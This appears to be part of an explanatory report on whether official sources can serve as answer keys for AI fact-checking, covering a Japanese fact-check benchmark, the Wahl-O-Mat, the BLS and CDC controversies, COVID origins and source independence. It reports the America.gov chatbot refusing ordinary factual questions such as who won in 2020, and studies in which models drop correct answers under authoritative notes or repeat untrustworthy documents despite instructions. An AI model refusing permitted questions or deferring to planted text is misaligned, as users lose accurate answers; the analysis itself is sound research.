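Both election studies could begin with the relevant election office. When the questions cover a wider range, the evaluator has to decide which sources may settle an answer before knowing what the questions will need. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* for JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test of how well language models check facts. Its 1,913 claims come from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three annotators judged each claim and could use only pages from 1,397 approved web domains.

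The researchers didn't pick these domains one by one. They admitted four groups, each of which some outside institution had already vetted:

| Group | What it contains | Who vets it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Domains reserved for governments, universities, companies and other incorporated bodies | The domain registry |
| Media | 73 newspapers, broadcasters and other organisations | Japan's newspaper association |
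| Companies | 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange | The exchange, through its listing rules |
| Wikipedia references | 322 domains that certain Japanese Wikipedia pages cite at least twice | Wikipedia's editors |

The researchers added the last two groups after a trial run in which annotators needed sources outside the other groups. They left out blogs and two fact-checking sites, since a fact-checker's article might state the verdict.

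A fixed list stops an annotator from choosing whichever page supports a favoured answer, and it lets outsiders see and criticise the choice. But the four institutions check very different things. The registry verifies that an organisation exists and is what it claims to be, but does not check the content of its web pages. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish good pages from bad ones on the same domain.

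This matters most for companies. Of the 667 pages that annotators used as evidence, 205 came from the national government and 180 from company domains. The researchers justify including listed companies because listing rules cover what they state about their own products, services and announcements. A company, like an election office, is the right authority on some questions because it decides the answers. It chooses what it sells and at what price, so its own site is the natural place to check.

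One test question is whether the vegan meal in Japan Airlines' business class was really just one banana. The airline's website would be good evidence of what is on the menu, because the airline decides that. It would be weaker evidence of what a particular passenger received, because the menu doesn't determine what was actually served and the airline would prefer one answer. A company's claim that its product works is even weaker evidence. The company's page is an accepted source under the list in all three cases, so annotators have to notice the difference themselves.

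The test also accounts well for answers that can change. Almost half of its questions have such answers, and every verdict applies to a recorded date. Election answer keys need recorded dates too, since August 4 was once the correct date for Arizona's primary. Annotators don't use the list to judge claims about what a government or company ought to do. They label those claims "unevaluable", and the researchers leave them out of the scores.

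### A party's word on its own position

Political parties are also authorities on their own positions. Before major German elections, the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that compares voters' views with those of the parties. Voters and parties agree, disagree or stay neutral on the same 38 or so statements, such as "a general speed limit should apply on all motorways". According to the agency's press material, the parties give and authorise their own replies.

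Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) use these replies as an answer key in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*. They asked 39 models how 64 parties had responded to statements from four federal elections, covering 4,788 replies in total. The best models, which included the fairly old GPT-4o Mini, were right 67.1% of the time. Always guessing "agree" would have been right 47.5% of the time.

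The key is as reliable a record of how a party replied as an election calendar is of election dates. It is slightly less reliable on the party's actual position, because a party can give a vague or tactical reply. According to 3pc's *In use millions of times*, an account by the firm that designed the tool, political scientists check the replies and ask a party to revise any that seem inconsistent.

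A party's statements can also conflict with each other. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) tested two German chatbots that inform voters mainly from party manifestos. Wahl.Chat's account of the parties' positions differed from their Wahl-O-Mat replies in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54%. For instance, the free-market FDP agreed in its Wahl-O-Mat reply that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's support for climate-friendly technology that it would disagree.

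That inference looks like a mistake, but some of the other mismatches may have arisen because the manifesto was vague or suggested the opposite position. An evaluator would have to check each answer against both documents to tell these apart. At least one of WAHLWEISE's answers was wrong by either standard. It denied that the Social Democrats supported further military aid to Ukraine, which the party had endorsed in both its reply and its manifesto.

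Some researchers use expert ratings of parties' positions rather than the parties' own statements. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini the policy views of 6,022 German voters and asked which party each should choose. They compared its advice with the results of a formula that uses political scientists' ratings of the parties on taxes, immigration and climate. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters, but Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did. Expert ratings can take account of what a party does as well as what it promises, so they are a better standard for how it will behave but a worse one for what it has officially committed to.

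Researchers also use the same replies to measure a model's own political leaning, and for that purpose no reply is correct. In *GermanPartiesQA* (2024), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues asked six models whether they agreed with 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements and found that all six leaned towards the left and the Greens. In a similar test by Dormuth and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers matched the Left Party's about 81% of the time and the AfD's about 27%. These percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, because a party's reply is close to conclusive on whether the party wants a motorway speed limit but is no evidence that Germany should have one.

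## Government statistics and health advice as evidence

A legislature determines a filing deadline by setting it, but a statistics bureau can get the unemployment rate wrong. The bureau chooses the definition of unemployment, including how recently someone must have looked for work, but it can't choose how many people meet that definition. Its published rate, like a health agency's advice on vaccines, is evidence about facts that would be the same if the agency had published nothing. A developer needs some argument for letting that evidence settle what a chatbot answers.

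### The argument for deference

The usual argument runs like this:

1. The agency knows more about the question than the person asking.
2. People who would gain from a particular answer can't change the agency's findings.
3. An outsider who weighs the evidence personally will be right less often than the agency.
4. So an AI system should treat the agency's statement as settling the matter.

Government agencies usually know more about their subjects than chatbot users do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys more than 100,000 businesses and public employers every month to estimate how many jobs the economy has gained or lost, and no chatbot user could do anything similar. But the agency's staff hold that knowledge, and a statement can go out under the agency's name without their involvement. Their knowledge is a reason to defer to a statement only if they wrote or at least approved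 it.

Government bodies vary a lot in how insulated they are from political pressure. Statistics bureaus tend to be more insulated than ministries because they announce their publication dates in advance and use methods that outsiders can read. Most still belong to a government whose leaders can replace the head of the bureau.

The claim that outsiders do worse rests on what philosophers call the track-record argument, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority is reliably right more often than a layperson, the layperson does best by adopting its answer, and mixing in their own evidence only lowers their accuracy. Suppose an agency is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a member of the public is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the agency will be right in most of those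 disagreements (28.5% of all questions, against 3.5% for the member of the public). Someone who follows the agency except in a random fifth of the disagreements will be right 90% of the time instead of 95%.

The result depends on the word "random". A person who overrides the agency only after learning of a reason to doubt a particular answer, such as a minister having rewritten it, may well do better than 95%.

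It is also unclear whether a language model counts as an outsider. A parent can't read forty vaccine studies before a clinic appointment, but a current chatbot can find and summarise many of them in minutes. But state media in the training data or a user's tone can shift a model's answers, and the developer may not notice when the model has weighed the evidence badly. One practical advantage of deferring to an agency is that anyone can check whether the chatbot did so.

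Even if an agency knows more than outsiders, is well insulated from pressure and is more accurate than they are, the best available source may still be wrong too often for a chatbot to state its answer as settled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of a month's job growth is about the best figure anyone has on the day it comes out, but the bureau revises it twice over the next two months as more employers reply. A chatbot should report that number and call it a first estimate.

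### One reason among others

Zagzebski defends preemptionism, the view that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons about a question. On the rival "total evidence" view, the person should weigh the authority's word with their other reasons, though it often deserves a lot of weight. Lange mainly discusses when people should defer to AI systems, but the debate began with human experts, and the objections to preemptionism apply to both. An authority can overlook something that a layperson knows. People who set aside all their own reasons in favour of a bad authority also have little left to help them notice that it is bad.

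Lange's rule is to defer by default, but to hold back in any of these situations:

- the question lies outside the authority's tested field
- there is evidence of bias or repeated error
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the person has independent evidence that the authority plausibly didn't consider

This approach seems about right for a chatbot that relies on government agencies. On most questions none of the exceptions applies, so the chatbot keeps nearly all the benefit of the agency's better record. The danger is that someone who dislikes a finding can nearly always call the agency biased. That matters less if the reasons for not relying on the agency are public, because people who like the finding can then check them too.

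Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is about what such grounds could be. Goldman, a philosopher, asks how a layperson who can't follow the technical evidence can choose between two experts who disagree. He thinks the layperson can look at five things:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
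- how people who are in a position to judge expertise rate them, including through degrees and professional posts
- signs of bias, or of an interest in one answer
- each expert's past record

A past record is probably the most useful of these where a layperson can get it. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check whether it happens on the predicted day. Statistics bureaus do fairly well here. The BLS, for example, compares its job estimates every year with records from employers' unemployment insurance taxes. Arguments are less reliable, because a fluent expert can seem to win an exchange and still be wrong. Goldman had mixed views about how well laypeople can judge experts, and all five kinds of evidence can mislead. But people can use them without reading a technical paper, and a chatbot could report most of them to a user who wants to know why it relies on one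 source over another.

### A chatbot that may use only official sources

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) notes its promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". This comes close to putting into practice the argument that AI systems should defer to official sources.

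Reporters soon found that those sources contradicted President Donald Trump. The examples below come from ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) and newsletter writer Judd Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026).

| Trump's claim | America.gov's answer | Official source |
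|---|---|---|
| Fraud decided the 2020 election | There was no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome | Federal assessments after the election |
| Grocery prices have "come way down" | They have not fallen sharply since January 2025 | BLS |
| Inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever | The official price index does not support this | BLS |
| Climate change is a "hoax" | Recent warming comes largely from human emissions | Federal climate-science pages |
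| The US requires "72 jabs" for children | It does not; the CDC gives guidance to clinicians | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |

While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions", including who won the 2020 election and whether Trump had been impeached, ABC News reported. According to Legum, it refused the question about grocery prices that afternoon but was answering such questions again by the evening.

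The next morning, the chatbot refused to tell the reporter Avery Lotz who had won in 2020, classing election results as "political commentary" (Lotz, 2026, *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*). It told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won, and it was answering Lotz again by the time the article came out that afternoon. The Straits Times reported another refusal that day, on the question about election fraud, although the chatbot still used BLS data to contradict Trump on inflation.

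Somebody in the administration may have ordered the refusals, but David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about an election may be so close to what the model treats as too political that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently. America.gov also stores some answers for up to two hours, so two users can get replies generated at different times. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could explain the refusals, but thought the chatbot's restrictions might also be pushing its answers toward what the president or his party wants.

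Chance is a better explanation for the scattered refusals on Wednesday than for a change that began during the president's speech. The timing suggests that somebody adjusted a setting, perhaps only to keep a new public service out of politics. Outsiders can't tell, because the agency that Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions did not immediately reply and the chatbot doesn't disclose its instructions. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

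A rule to "follow the government" could not have determined how America.gov should answer, because the president and the BLS are both part of the government. The chatbot mostly followed the records instead of the president's remarks. Goldman's criteria support that choice, since the BLS collected the price data by a published method and Trump had an obvious interest in one answer. But the White House controls the chatbot, so it can also decide which government sources the public hears from. If a chatbot refused only the questions on which the records embarrass the president, all its answers could be accurate and users would still get a slanted picture.

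### The statistics bureau after its head was fired

America.gov's answers about prices relied on the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose head Trump had fired the year before. On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported that the US economy had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump called the numbers rigged, offered no evidence, and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

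Such revisions are routine, though these were unusually large. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the firing groundless and explained that a commissioner sees the figures only after the staff have finished them.

If Beach is right, replacing the commissioner is not an easy way to change a number. The bureau's later data also kept contradicting the president, as America.gov's users saw. Both points are decent evidence that the figures remained insulated from political pressure, but weaker evidence that they will stay so, because a new commissioner can influence methods and budgets and knows what happened to the last one. An evaluator can reasonably keep BLS figures in an answer key while checking whether the bureau changes its methods without publishing a reason and whether its figures diverge from private payroll data and tax records.

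### The CDC changes its mind about autism

The CDC is a harder case because its official answer changed. Until November 19, 2025, its page on autism and vaccines said "Vaccines do not cause autism" and cited studies that had found no link. The Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* compares the old and new versions. The CDC now calls the old sentence "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers have not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

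The old sentence remains as a heading with an asterisk. According to the footnote in November 2025, the heading had stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, had cast the deciding vote to advance the nomination of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. A later version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* replaces that explanation with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism.

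The health department argued that the old sentence broke the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. It cited official reviews from 1991 to 2021 that had found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The CDC acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, but objects that the studies only observed children and ran no experiments. The department also accused earlier officials of using the old sentence to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

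The reviews are the strongest of these reasons. The sentence "vaccines do not cause autism" covers every vaccine, and researchers have studied MMR much more than most of the others. A careful chatbot could mention that. But finding too little evidence to accept or reject a link does not support a link. Hardly any medicine could meet the demand that studies "rule out" the possibility, because a study can always miss a small enough effect. RNZ (2025) reported that scientists objected to this part of the new page in particular.

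Scientists mostly replied with the evidence that the new page plays down. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited 40 high-quality studies of 5.6 million people in seven countries, none of which found a link between vaccines and autism, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. One of the largest studies followed more than 650,000 Danish children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism, and found no significant difference in autism rates between those who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not. The CDC's new section on MMR omits this study (KEYT, 2025).

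The CDC also writes that autism diagnoses have risen along with the number of vaccines infants receive, but concedes that correlation doesn't prove causation. The Los Angeles Times reported that several researchers attribute the rise in diagnoses to a broader definition of autism and better monitoring.

A layperson could see that the new page deserves less trust than the old one without judging any of this evidence. Debra Houry, formerly the CDC's chief medical officer, told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the agency's scientists had nothing to do with the change. Houry had resigned that August, so her account was not first-hand, but other facts pointed the same way. The agency's acting director was not a scientist, and Kennedy had fired all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chosen their replacements, according to RNZ. Although the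 CDC still employed many people who knew more about vaccines than any parent, they apparently didn't write the page.

Three of Lange's grounds for holding back therefore applied: there was evidence of bias, comparably reliable authorities disagreed, and the page had left out evidence from the Danish study. Goldman's criteria also support holding back, with one exception: a reader who went only by the arguments on the page might well be impressed by its dates, footnotes and quotations from real reviews.

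A federal judge restored some of the agency's insulation from political pressure. The judge suspended the appointments of thirteen members of the vaccine committee and put recent changes to the childhood vaccine schedule on hold, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. The government was still fighting the ruling in October 2026, when a federal appeals panel heard its case, according to a news summary on the site Viral Truths.

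### What the new wording did to readers and to chatbots

Official wording on vaccines and autism matters because few people hold firm views on the subject. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of US adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Fewer than 5% thought it "definitely true", and most chose "probably true" or "probably false".

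CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment, published in *Science*, in which the psychologist Robert Böhm and colleagues tested the effect of the CDC's wording on 2,989 US adults. One group read the old statement, another read the new one, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale. People who had read the new wording judged vaccines to be riskier and were less inclined to get recommended ones. They also trusted the CDC less and showed more conspiratorial thinking. The effects were similar across political affiliations.

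Participants answered right after reading the text, so the effects may fade, and a survey can't show whether anyone later skipped a vaccine. In the new wording, the agency accuses health authorities of ignoring evidence. Readers seem to have applied the accusation to the agency itself, which may explain why their trust in it dropped. A chatbot that repeated the page as settled fact would probably have both effects on its users. About a third of US adults now use chatbots for health information, according to KFF.

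So far the major chatbots don't seem to repeat the CDC's position on vaccines and autism. In October 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's centre for behavioural economics asked ChatGPT a series of questions about the measles vaccine. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, and cited the CDC's recommendation of two doses. So ChatGPT followed the CDC on the schedule but not on autism, as someone judging the agency's claims one by one might. This informal test of one chatbot is only a rough guide.

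*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) collected 5,400 answers about vaccine safety that six AI systems gave to simulated users, who ranged from strongly sceptical of vaccines to strongly accepting. A single model, GPT-5.5, scored every answer from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). When the user gave no view, OpenAI's GPT averaged 9.80 and Anthropic's Claude 8.44. Neither refused to answer, and the user's attitude hardly changed GPT's answers and didn't change Claude's at all. GPT-5.5 may favour answers in its own family's style, so the gap between the two systems means less than the fact that both scored high.

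Evaluators have kept the old answer too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of chatbots that tell users what they seem to want to hear, includes examples that the researchers used to check their grading. In one, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The researchers fail a reply that calls the picture "complex and still debated" and approve one that says the scientific consensus strongly rejects a link. An evaluator who used the CDC's new page as the standard would probably have to reverse those grades.

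None of this work compares answers from before and after November 2025, so the new page may have slightly changed some models' answers. America.gov is more likely than most to be affected, because its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Gounder, a physician, asked it 37 health questions, including some on autism and vaccines, and found both right and wrong answers.

### When following the authorities closed a question too early

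In the early years of COVID-19, large platforms roughly followed the recognised health authorities rather than governments. Their experience is relevant to anyone who takes the CDC case as a reason to do the same. In April 2020 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that the company would remove anything that went against World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations. Deference seemed reasonable because YouTube's moderators knew little about viruses, the WHO knew a lot, and people were sharing dangerous advice about cures.

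In April 2020, the CDC was advising the general public to wear cloth masks, while the WHO saw no good evidence for masks on healthy people outside hospitals. The WHO changed its advice in June. Someone who argued for masks in April therefore agreed with the CDC but contradicted the WHO, and by June agreed with both.

Claims about the virus's origin caused more lasting trouble. In February 2021 Facebook, after consulting the WHO and others, added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of falsehoods it would remove. It dropped the rule in May, on the day President Biden told US intelligence agencies to look into the origin again. The rule was narrower than many people remember, since a natural virus collected by researchers could have escaped by accident without being man-made. But in public argument people often treated the two claims as one, so a ban on the first made the second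 look disreputable.

The origin of Covid-19 is still unresolved. In January 2025 the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in leaning toward a laboratory origin, though with low confidence. Other US intelligence agencies had leaned toward natural spread from animals. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary information. A White House web page presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. An AI system that deferred to official sources would therefore give different answers depending on which source it used.

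Goldman's criteria would have helped people judge claims about the origin of COVID-19 in 2020. One of the best-known early statements against a laboratory origin was a letter from scientists in *The Lancet*. The zoologist Peter Daszak, who helped to organise it, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the journal published a fuller account of his interests only in June 2021. Those interests were a reason to want confirmation from people who didn't share them, though they didn't make him wrong.

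The vaccine question and the origin question differ mainly in their evidence. Researchers had looked for a link between vaccines and autism for over two decades, in several countries, and any competent team could repeat the work. In early 2021 the origin question was about a year old, and a government with a strong interest in the answer held much of the relevant evidence. An authority's statement about the origin therefore deserved much less weight, however distinguished the authority. Facebook stated an answer as settled and also removed the opposite view, so its users had less chance of noticing a mistake.

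### Comparing many authorities

Perhaps the problem is relying on a single agency, and an AI system should compare many agencies, countries and professional societies. This works well for vaccines and autism. Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change* (2025) reported that officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii rejected the CDC's new claim within days. In December 2025 the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the evidence, including studies of aluminium in vaccines, and again found no causal link. Kennedy has no power over the WHO or Danish researchers, so a chatbot that compared all these sources would have found that almost none agreed with the CDC.

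The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre asked 1,006 US adults whose advice they would accept if the CDC disagreed with a major professional body such as the American Medical Association. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), 35% would be more likely to accept the professional body's recommendation.

Comparison also gives sensible results for COVID-19. It would have marked masks as disputed in April 2020, and it marks the virus's origin as open now.

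One objection is that comparing authorities confuses people. KFF reports that some vaccine scientists warn that when state and federal guidance diverge, parents may not know which to follow and may lose trust in both. That harm is real, but the authorities cause it by disagreeing, and a chatbot that cites only one of them hides the disagreement. It can do better by giving the answer the evidence supports and briefly explaining why one agency departs from it.

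Someone also has to choose which bodies to compare. A developer who wanted a particular answer could add obscure societies that support it until they outnumbered the rest, and a plain count would give a two-year-old advocacy group the same weight as a national academy. The harder problem is that authorities often rely on one another. Many national agencies followed the WHO's early advice on COVID-19, and nearly everyone who studied the origin of the virus depended on the same limited data from China. When ten agencies repeat one finding, their agreement adds little evidence, and how much it adds depends on how likely they are to share the same mistake.

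## Whether a source is independent of the answer it checks

A chatbot that agrees with an official source may have taken its answer from that source, just as one agency may rely on another. Their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right only if each could have been wrong without the other.

Two sources are statistically independent if, given the truth, an error by one does not make the same error by the other more likely. The condition "given the truth" is needed because two good sources often agree because both are right. The test is therefore whether their mistakes coincide more often than chance would explain.

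People easily confuse independence with insulation from outside pressure. Insulation affects how often a source is wrong and in which direction, while independence affects how much a second source adds to the first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics may be completely free of political pressure, but a model that learned a jobs figure from the bureau's press release will repeat any mistake in it. A propaganda outlet has no insulation, yet its errors may be unrelated to those of a chatbot that was given none of its material.

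When an official body sets a fact by deciding it, it hardly matters whether the source is independent of the answer it checks. A chatbot that copies the right deadline from the election office serves voters well. Independence matters more when the official source only provides evidence about the fact, as it does on the safety of a vaccine.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose that an AI and an official source each affirm 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that a claim is equally likely to be true or false before either answers. Given only the source's affirmation, the probability that the claim is true is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. How much the AI's agreement raises that probability depends on how the AI got its answer.

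| How the AI answers | Both affirm, if the claim is true | Both affirm, if the claim is false | Probability of truth when both affirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the source | 81% | 4% | 95% |
| By copying the source 60% of the time | 86.4% | 13.6% | 86% |
| By always copying the source | 90% | 20% | 82% |

If the AI and the source are independent, both affirm a true claim 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and a false one 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so 81 of every 85 agreements, or about 95%, concern true claims. If the AI always copies the source, its agreement is certain and therefore adds no evidence, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 82%. Copying 60% of the time removes about two thirds of the benefit of a second opinion. A hundred websites that reprint one press release also leave the probability at 82%, while three independent sources would raise it to almost 99%.

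Disagreement between the AI and the source remains informative even when the AI often copies the source. If the AI affirms a claim that the source denies, the claim has a 36% chance of being true, whether the AI never copies or copies 60% of the time, because the AI can only disagree when it hasn't copied. Evaluators tend to treat these disagreements as errors to fix, but they also show that the AI must have had some other basis for its answer.

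Nobody knows how often a chatbot copies from a source, and the best clue that it has is a shared mistake. If an agency's page gives an odd wrong date and the chatbot gives the same one, the chatbot probably got it from that page, since it could have given many other wrong dates. Teachers catch copying in exams the same way. Agreement on correct answers is much less informative, because two students who both studied will also agree.

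### Why a flawed key rewards conformity

The problem gets worse when the official source supplies the answer key. Suppose the key is right about 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims. An AI that is right 98% of the time, with errors unrelated to the key's, will match the key on 882 of those 900. It will also match on 2 of the other 100, by making the same mistake as the key, so it will score 88.4%.

| AI | Correct answers out of 1,000 | Answers that match the key |
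|---|---|---|
| Never copies the key | 980 | 884 |
| Copies the key on half the questions | 940 | 942 |
| Always copies the key | 900 | 1,000 |

The more the AI copies the key, the higher it scores and the less often it is right. The evaluator would mark 116 of the independent AI's answers as errors, although 98 of them are correct. A developer who used this score to choose between versions of a model would choose the one that repeats the key's mistakes, and a developer who trained a model on the key would teach it those mistakes directly.

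A flawed answer key can still rank AI systems correctly if their errors are independent of the key's errors. An AI with independent errors that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, while the better AI would score 88.4%. Random mistakes in the key narrow the gap between scores, but mistakes that an AI shares with the key can reverse the ranking.

Medical researchers know this problem well. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of people who have the disease, but the comparison test used to check it detects only half. If the two tests miss patients independently of each other, the new test is positive for 80% of the patients the comparison test detected, which is the correct figure. If the tests tend to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4 among people who are ill, the new test appears to detect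 96%.

Even independent errors in the reference standard can badly distort a classifier's score when positive cases are rare. In an example from *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, 100 of 1,000 cases are truly positive and the standard mislabels a tenth of all cases. It therefore labels 180 cases positive, half of them wrongly. A classifier that catches 80% of the true positives then appears to catch only 50%. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot can spot the few false statements in a mostly true collection could easily get a similarly misleading score.

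An evaluator who knows how often the key is wrong can correct the score if the AI's errors are independent of the key's. Subtracting the key's 10% error rate from 88.4% and dividing by 0.8 gives the true 98%. But if the AI copies the key on a tenth of the questions, the same correction gives 99.5% for a system that is right 97.2% of the time. For an AI that always copies, it gives an impossible 112.5%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several published correction methods on simulated tests that shared errors, and all of them performed poorly, though they were not designed for that situation.

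### Official text in the training data

A model can lose its independence from an official source during training. Waight and colleagues found about 41 Chinese documents that matched state-coordinated media for every one from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would leave most of the material in. A user who checked the model's answer against one of the other websites might think they had found a separate source.

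Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. That was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests the models had seen the official wording during training, but it doesn't show how much that wording affected their answers.

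Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original Llama 2 model answered that it is. After further training on 64,000 news articles scripted by the government, it answered that China is a democratic country. Training it instead on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics changed the answer less, and the model said that China has a hybrid system. If someone checked the model trained on scripted articles against a state newspaper, the two would agree because the model had learned from state news.

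The pattern seems to extend beyond China. Waight and colleagues compared answers in English with answers in the main language of 37 countries, each home to most of that language's speakers. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government. Other differences between countries could explain part of this, but the experiments on China make media control a plausible cause. A smaller study of vaccine schedules suggested that health authorities influence models in a similar way. A chatbot can therefore pick up a well-insulated agency's errors without anyone trying to manipulate either.

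Some governments do seem to be trying to influence training data. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an openly available language model, a network of Russian propaganda sites known as Pravda published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into training data rather than to reach readers. The model's developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, along with Russian-language pages on certain topics where Russian law suppresses other views. Many pages by writers who can't legally disagree come close to being a single source. Filtering restores some independence, but it also gives the developer more control over the answers, because the developer decides which topics to filter.

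### Copying from a page the chatbot has just read

Retrieval makes copying more direct. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested how easily a note with a wrong answer could mislead a model that otherwise got only 0.9% of multiple-choice questions wrong. The error rate rose to 6.6% when another participant signed the note and worded it tentatively, and to 49.9% when the session's organiser signed it and worded it firmly. It reached 90% when the organiser's note came before the question and included a false explanation. A named professor had about the same effect as the organiser. The experiment used one model and one language, so other models may be harder to mislead. But it shows that a model can abandon answers it would have got right because an authority contradicts them, which is a problem when people use the model to check authorities.

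Models may do this even when they can tell good sources from bad ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models a single untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction, and told them to ignore anything unreliable. Every model repeated the document's figure more than a third of the time, and most did so nearly always, although all could correctly say which kinds of source were better. The models that reasoned at length before answering did better, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

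Evaluators can also create the dependence themselves. Li and colleagues scored the accuracy of models' answers about disputed territories by how well they agreed with Wikipedia. Letting models retrieve Wikipedia articles raised the score in seven of eight settings, while letting them retrieve state media lowered it in eight of sixteen and raised it in two. Wikipedia is probably a better guide to these disputes than state media, but part of its advantage here must come from the models reading the source they were graded against. A fairer test would take its answer key from another source, such as court rulings or a panel of historians. Li and colleagues count Wikipedia as only one source, because all its articles follow the same editorial rules.

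Fact-checking sites raise the same difficulty. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles and reworded them to make chatbots less likely to find the originals. The chatbots still cited at least one fact-checking site in between 63% and 90% of conversations. This did not undermine the study, which was about the sources chatbots cite. But an evaluator who used the fact-checkers' verdicts as the answer key would often be comparing a chatbot's answer with a page the chatbot had just retrieved. That is a good reason to exclude such sites from admissible evidence, as the Japanese fact-checking test did.

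On the war in Ukraine, Vykopal and colleagues found around 130 citations of disinformation sources. Roughly three quarters led to outlets tied to Russian propaganda, including one from the Pravda network. But for every chatbot, low-credibility sites averaged under 3% of the citations the researchers could rate.

### Official reports that AI helped to write

Official sources can also take their errors from AI. In May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, with more than 500 citations. Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) reports that seven of the cited sources do not appear to exist. The report named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of one of them, which surprised her. The news outlet NOTUS, which discovered the problem with these sources, also found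 studies that the report had misinterpreted, according to their authors. PolitiFact cites a Washington Post article in which experts thought that AI may have garbled the science, though an invented citation doesn't prove that AI was involved.

South Africa's case is clearer. The government published a draft national AI policy in which at least six of the 67 academic citations were false, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. The responsible minister said unverified AI-generated citations were the most plausible explanation, and the government withdrew the draft after 17 days, Scroll.in reported. The cabinet had already approved it without anyone checking the references, according to The Next Web.

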